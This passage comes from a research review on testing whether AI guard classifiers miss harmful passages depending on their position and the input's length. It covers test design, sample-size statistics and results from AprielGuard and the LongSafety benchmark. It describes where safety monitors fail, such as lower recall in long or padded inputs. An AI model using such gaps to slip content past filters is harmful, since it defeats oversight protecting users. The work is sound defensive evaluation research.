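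An additional pass over the whole input can catch combinations that chunking misses. In the routing system, the guard model makes this pass first. In the researchers' comparisons, keeping its "unsafe" verdicts raised the average over the five test sets by only 0.1 to 0.3 points. But these test sets don't focus on harm that exists only in combination, so they can't measure the main benefit. The whole-input pass is also least reliable on the longest inputs, where the six models caught only 29% of harmful passages without splitting.

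Pramod and colleagues also test a monitor for AI agents that could avoid both problems. It first quotes parts of the conversation so far, then judges the quotes together. This removes most of the filler but can keep evidence from different places. But if the first step leaves out something important, the second can't recover it.

### Training on long inputs

A guard model trained on long inputs could classify the whole text in one pass. This would avoid the extra false alarms that come from classifying chunks separately, and the model could still detect harm spread across the text. Kasundra and colleagues trained AprielGuard, which has eight billion parameters, on examples of up to 32,000 tokens. They tested it on 282 inputs of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, with harmful text inserted at different positions in reports, conversations and retrieved documents.

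AprielGuard caught 96% of the harmful long inputs and wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless ones. On shorter public test sets, these rates were 89% and 11%, so there is no sign that the model does worse on long inputs. When it explained its reasoning before giving a verdict, its recall fell to 78% on the long inputs but dropped by only two points on the public sets.

These results are promising, but the test is small and only 118 of its inputs exceed 16,000 tokens. The researchers report no results by position and did not run other guard models on the same inputs. They created both the training data and the test, so the test may resemble the training data more than real traffic does.

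Long training inputs greatly improved one of Google DeepMind's probes, but a guard model works differently, so its gain from long training examples is unknown. A direct test would be to train the same guard model twice, once on short examples and once on long documents containing the same harmful passages, and compare recall at equal false-positive rates.

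## How to test for position effects

To measure a position effect, a test has to move the harmful passage and keep everything else the same. None of the guard model studies described so far does this fully. Chen and colleagues, for example, put each passage at only one position, so their results for different positions come from different passages. The table sets out a design that another team could run.

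| Design choice | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| Put the same passages at every position, with the total length fixed | Mistaking an effect of length, or of harder passages, for one of position |
| Put matched harmless passages in the same places | Reporting high recall where the classifier simply flags more of everything |
| Choose one threshold in advance | Adjusting away a difference that users would experience |
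| Use several kinds of filler, and test the filler alone | Crediting the classifier for flags that the filler caused |
| Have people label the passages in context | Scoring against a label that the surrounding text has changed |
| Count tokens after filling in the template | Treating text that doesn't fit in the window as misjudged |
| Count unreadable answers separately | Treating a formatting failure as a verdict |
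| Report every model at every position | Averaging away opposite patterns |

### Moving only the passage

The test starts with about 500 harmful passages. The classifier first classifies each one alone, which shows how well it detects the harm without filler. The researchers then choose filler documents of several lengths, such as 256, 2,048, 8,192 and 16,384 words, and insert each passage at the start, at the end and at three points in between. At a given length, each passage keeps the same filler document for all five positions, so only the amount of filler before and after it changes. Adding text in front of a passage would not isolate the effect of position, because it also lengthens the input and reduces the passage's share of it.

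The passages should also range from blatant to subtle. Ghorbanpour and Fraser found that language models detect explicit abuse more reliably than implied abuse. If a test uses only explicit passages, the classifier may catch nearly all of them at every position, which could hide a position effect.

### Matched harmless passages and a fixed threshold

Each harmful passage needs a harmless counterpart of similar topic, format and length. The hypothetical figures below show why.

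| | Start | Middle |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful passages flagged, both classifiers | 80% | 60% |
| Harmless passages flagged, classifier A | 10% | 10% |
| Harmless passages flagged, classifier B | 30% | 10% |

Both classifiers have 20 percentage points more recall when the harmful content is at the start. Classifier A is better at recognizing harm there, while classifier B flags both harmful and harmless content 20 points more often there. Measuring only recall would not reveal this difference.

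Researchers should set the threshold on separate harmless inputs, for example at a 5% false-positive rate, and use the same threshold at every position. Choosing the best threshold for each position would hide part of the position effect, because the location of a harmful passage isn't known when the classifier is in use. The threshold can vary with input length, which is known, as long as researchers fix the threshold for each length before the test.

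Recording a classifier's scores as well as its verdicts reveals position effects that don't move the score across the threshold. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends using a model's probabilities instead of sampled answers where possible, because this removes the random variation between answers.

### Choosing the filler

Running the classifier on each filler document alone shows how often the filler triggers a flag. Chen and colleagues discarded every flagged document, which keeps the labels clean but leaves unusually innocuous filler. A better test would include a second set of filler made of harmless text that resembles harmful text, such as news reports about crimes.

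Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) provides evidence that such text matters. It tested how well 18 language models find a fact in a long text. Chroma sells retrieval software, which selects short, relevant pieces of text for a model to read, so it benefits from evidence that models handle long inputs badly. But Chroma also published its code, so others can check the results.

Chroma wrote "distractors", which are sentences that resemble the answer to a question but are wrong. If the question asked for the best writing advice from a classmate, a distractor might give a professor's advice instead. One distractor lowered accuracy and four lowered it further, and these effects were larger in longer inputs. Some distractors lowered accuracy much more than others, so a safety test needs many borderline texts.

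Accuracy also fell faster as the input got longer when the question and the passage were less similar in meaning. The better models could answer even the less similar questions when the input was short, so those questions were not simply too hard. This fits the earlier suggestion that guard models miss passages that share few words with their list of unsafe categories, though Chroma did not test classification.

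Chroma found no notable difference between 11 positions in this retrieval task. But when models had to copy a long run of repeated words containing one odd word, they put the odd word in the right place most often when it came early. A model can be sensitive to position in one task and not in another, so a retrieval test can't replace a test of the classifier's own task.

### Labels that change in context

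Filler can also change whether a passage is harmful. A threat that is harmful on its own may be harmless as dialogue in a novel. In *Toxicity Detection* (2020), one group rated 250 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages without context, and another group rated them with context. The group that saw the context rated nine comments as more toxic and four as less toxic than the other group did.

That is 5% of the comments, as large as the position difference a careful test might look for. Some of the changes may come from differences between the two groups of raters rather than from the context. Random encyclopedia text probably changes fewer labels than conversations do, but raters should check a sample of every kind of filler. If a passage's label changes at any position, researchers should remove that passage from every position, so that all positions still contain the same passages.

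### Unread text and unreadable answers

Before each run, the software should fill in the classifier's template, count the tokens and check that the total fits in the context window. WildGuard, for example, builds on a version of Mistral 7B with a window of about 32,000 tokens, which is too small for the longest inputs in the test by Chen and colleagues. Its near-zero recall on those inputs is therefore not a fair measure of how well it detects harmful content, although its recall was almost as low on inputs half as long, which do fit.

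Every result should be recorded as "unsafe", "safe", unreadable or too long. Combining these categories can make an effect appear where there is none. For NemotronGuard V3, the apparent false-positive rate rose from 14% on the shortest inputs to 46% on the longest, but unreadable answers could account for the whole increase.

Leaving out failed answers can mislead too. Chroma excluded refusals from its copying test and reported their frequency separately. It also dropped GPT-3.5 Turbo after the model produced no output for 60% of the tasks. If a classifier gives more unreadable answers when the passage is in the middle, recall calculated from only the readable answers could look the same at every position. A report therefore has to give the number of failures at each position alongside recall.

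### Results for each model

Averaging results across classifiers can hide position effects. If one classifier catches 90% of harmful passages at the start and 50% at the end, and another does the reverse, their average is 70% at both ends. Combining results for prompts and replies can also hide these effects, since guard models are weakest at different positions in the two.

A full report would therefore give the number of passages, the recall, the false-positive rate and the number of failed answers for each combination of model, position, length and kind of filler. With four lengths, five positions and three kinds of filler, the table would have 60 rows per model. Most readers will want only a summary, but others can recalculate it from the full table.

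### How many passages the test needs

Small tests can't detect moderate position effects. If a classifier catches 35 of 50 passages, its recall is 70%, and the usual formula gives this 95% interval:

70% ± 1.96 · √(0.7 · 0.3 / 50) = 70% ± 13 points

True recall could plausibly be from 57% to 83%, and this interval is slightly too narrow. In simulations, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found that the formula's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time with 100 test items. The formula also fails at the extremes. If a classifier catches all 50 passages, the formula gives an interval of zero width, as if perfect recall were certain. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which runs from 93% to 100% for 50 out of 50.

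Miller also gives a formula for the number of items needed to detect a difference δ:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · V / δ²

The value 1.96 sets the risk of a false discovery at 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size δ (80% power). V measures how much the results vary from passage to passage.

Suppose recall is 70% at the start and 65% in the middle, so δ is 0.05. With different passages at the two positions, V is 0.7 · 0.3 + 0.65 · 0.35, or about 0.44. The test then needs about 1,400 passages per position.

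When the same passages are tested at both positions, only those whose verdict changes add to the variation. If the classifier catches 10% of the passages only at the start and 5% only in the middle, recall still differs by 5 points, but V is only about 0.15, so the test needs about 470 passages. For five positions, reusing passages reduces the number to collect from about 7,000 to 470.

The saving depends on how many verdicts change, which a small pilot test can estimate.

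| Caught only at the start | Caught only in the middle | Passages needed |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5% | 2.5% | about 310 |
| 10% | 5% | about 470 |
| 17.5% | 12.5% | about 940 |

These numbers apply to one comparison, but five positions make ten pairs. If position had no effect, testing every pair at the 5% level would still produce at least one false discovery about 29% of the time. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) discusses the same problem for comparisons of several models, and fits one statistical model to all the results. It is simpler to choose one comparison in advance, such as the edge-middle gap. Testing each pair at the 0.5% level also works, but requires about 800 passages instead of 470.

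A passage that is hard to recognize in one kind of filler is probably hard in the others, so testing 470 passages in three kinds of filler does not produce 1,410 independent results. Miller found that accounting for related questions made the margin of error three times as large on one reading test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) accounts for related items by resampling whole questions with all their variants. In a position test, this means repeatedly drawing passages at random, each with all its positions and fillers, and recalculating the result.

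Some classifiers, especially those that reason before answering, can give different verdicts on the same input. Averaging over repeated runs can then make smaller differences detectable. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025), two typical models have to differ by about 11 points on a coding test of 164 problems for the difference to be statistically significant. Comparing them problem by problem lowers this threshold to 8 points, and also averaging over repeated answers lowers it to between 2 and 4. Repeated runs don't help if the classifier always gives the same verdict on the same input.

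Two checks can show whether the test works. *A Calibrated Instrument* includes a null test, which compares two samples that should not differ. To run one for position effects, researchers could keep the position fixed and swap one filler document for another of the same kind, which should leave average recall about the same. To check that the test detects a known position effect, they could cut off the second half of some inputs. Recall for passages in that half should then fall to the rate at which the classifier flags filler alone.

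A small test can miss a real difference, so finding none doesn't show that position doesn't matter. To support that claim, researchers should decide beforehand which difference is too small to matter, say 5 points, and check that the whole confidence interval lies within 5 points of zero. Suppose moving the harmful content changes 15% of verdicts, but the changes cancel out and leave no overall difference. With 470 passages, the interval extends about 3.5 points either side of zero, which is within the limit, but with 50 passages it extends about 11 points, which is too wide.

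### LongSafety and the placement of instructions

The 2025 benchmark *LongSafety*, by Lu, Cheng and colleagues, uses real documents instead of assembled filler. Crowd workers collected web pages on topics such as fraud and self-harm and wrote instructions that might lead a model to give an unsafe reply. The 1,543 cases cover seven kinds of harm and six tasks, including summarizing and answering questions. The documents average 5,424 words.

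The researchers tested 16 models, all now outdated, giving each model every instruction twice, once before the document and once after it. They counted a case as safe only if both replies were safe. The two Claude 3.5 models were safe in about 77% of cases, and all the others in fewer than 55%. In a smaller test with four models, replies were least safe when the document was relevant to the instruction. Adding a strong safety reminder to the prompt raised GPT-4o's score from 40% to 95%, which means much of the unsafe behavior was avoidable.

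*LongSafety* compares these scores with the models' replies to the instruction alone. But without a document, a model gives one reply per case instead of two, so it has fewer chances to fail. Even if the document had no effect, a model that gives a safe reply 90% of the time would give two safe replies only 81% of the time, assuming its failures were independent.

The published scores still limit the average safety rate over the two placements. If both replies are safe in a fraction s of cases, that average can't be higher than (1 + s)/2.

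| Model | Safe without a document | Both replies safe with a document | Highest possible average per placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 89.9% | 77.7% | 88.9% |
| GPT-4o | 73.7% | 40.4% | 70.2% |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 55.6% | 25.9% | 63.0% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 74.2% | 13.4% | 56.7% |

The documents therefore made the smaller Llama model less safe by at least 17 points on average. These scores don't prove that the larger model became less safe, but it probably did, because the highest possible average assumes that no case had two unsafe replies.

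The combined score also doesn't show whether placement matters. A model that always fails when the instruction comes first gets the same score as one that always fails when it comes last. Lu and colleagues show two examples, one from Claude 3.5 Haiku and one from Llama 3.1, in which the model gave an unsafe reply when the instruction came before the document and a safe one when it came after. They suggest that the long document drew attention away from the earlier instruction. But two selected examples can't show how often this happens. The benchmark also never puts an instruction in the middle.

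Publishing the two safety rates separately would be an easy improvement. Small differences between them would still be hard to interpret, because an AI judge labeled the replies and was right on 92% of a 500-reply test set. If the judge makes more errors with one placement than the other, those errors alone could create a difference of a few points. Since the benchmark measures whether models answer safely, even a clear placement effect might not apply to classifiers.

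### Inserted passages and natural documents

Inserting passages into filler lets researchers control each factor separately, which Ghorbanpour and Fraser argue would be impossible with coherent documents. They acknowledge that their lists of unrelated sentences may make detection easier, since the model doesn't have to follow a narrative. Chroma's results support this concern, since models found facts more easily after Chroma shuffled the filler's sentences. A test with jumbled filler may therefore underestimate how much harm a classifier misses in ordinary documents.

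Natural inputs have the opposite problem. In a real conversation, a harmful request near the end often builds on earlier turns, while one at the start stands alone, so differences in recall could come from the kind of request. Harmful inputs are also rare. At the harassment rate of 0.88% mentioned earlier, finding 470 examples would take about 53,000 conversations, and most of those might be short. Searching only among inputs the classifier has already flagged would take less work, but it would leave out the cases the classifier misses and make recall look far too high.

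Inserted passages are better for finding out whether position matters, but natural inputs are needed to check how large the effect is in practice. Researchers can sometimes combine the two methods. The comments in a forum thread or the documents in a set of search results often still make sense in another order, so researchers can move the harmful one without writing filler. If a classifier loses 20 points when the harmful content is in the middle of assembled text but only 5 when it is in the middle of a reordered thread, the assembled text probably exaggerates the problem for forum threads.
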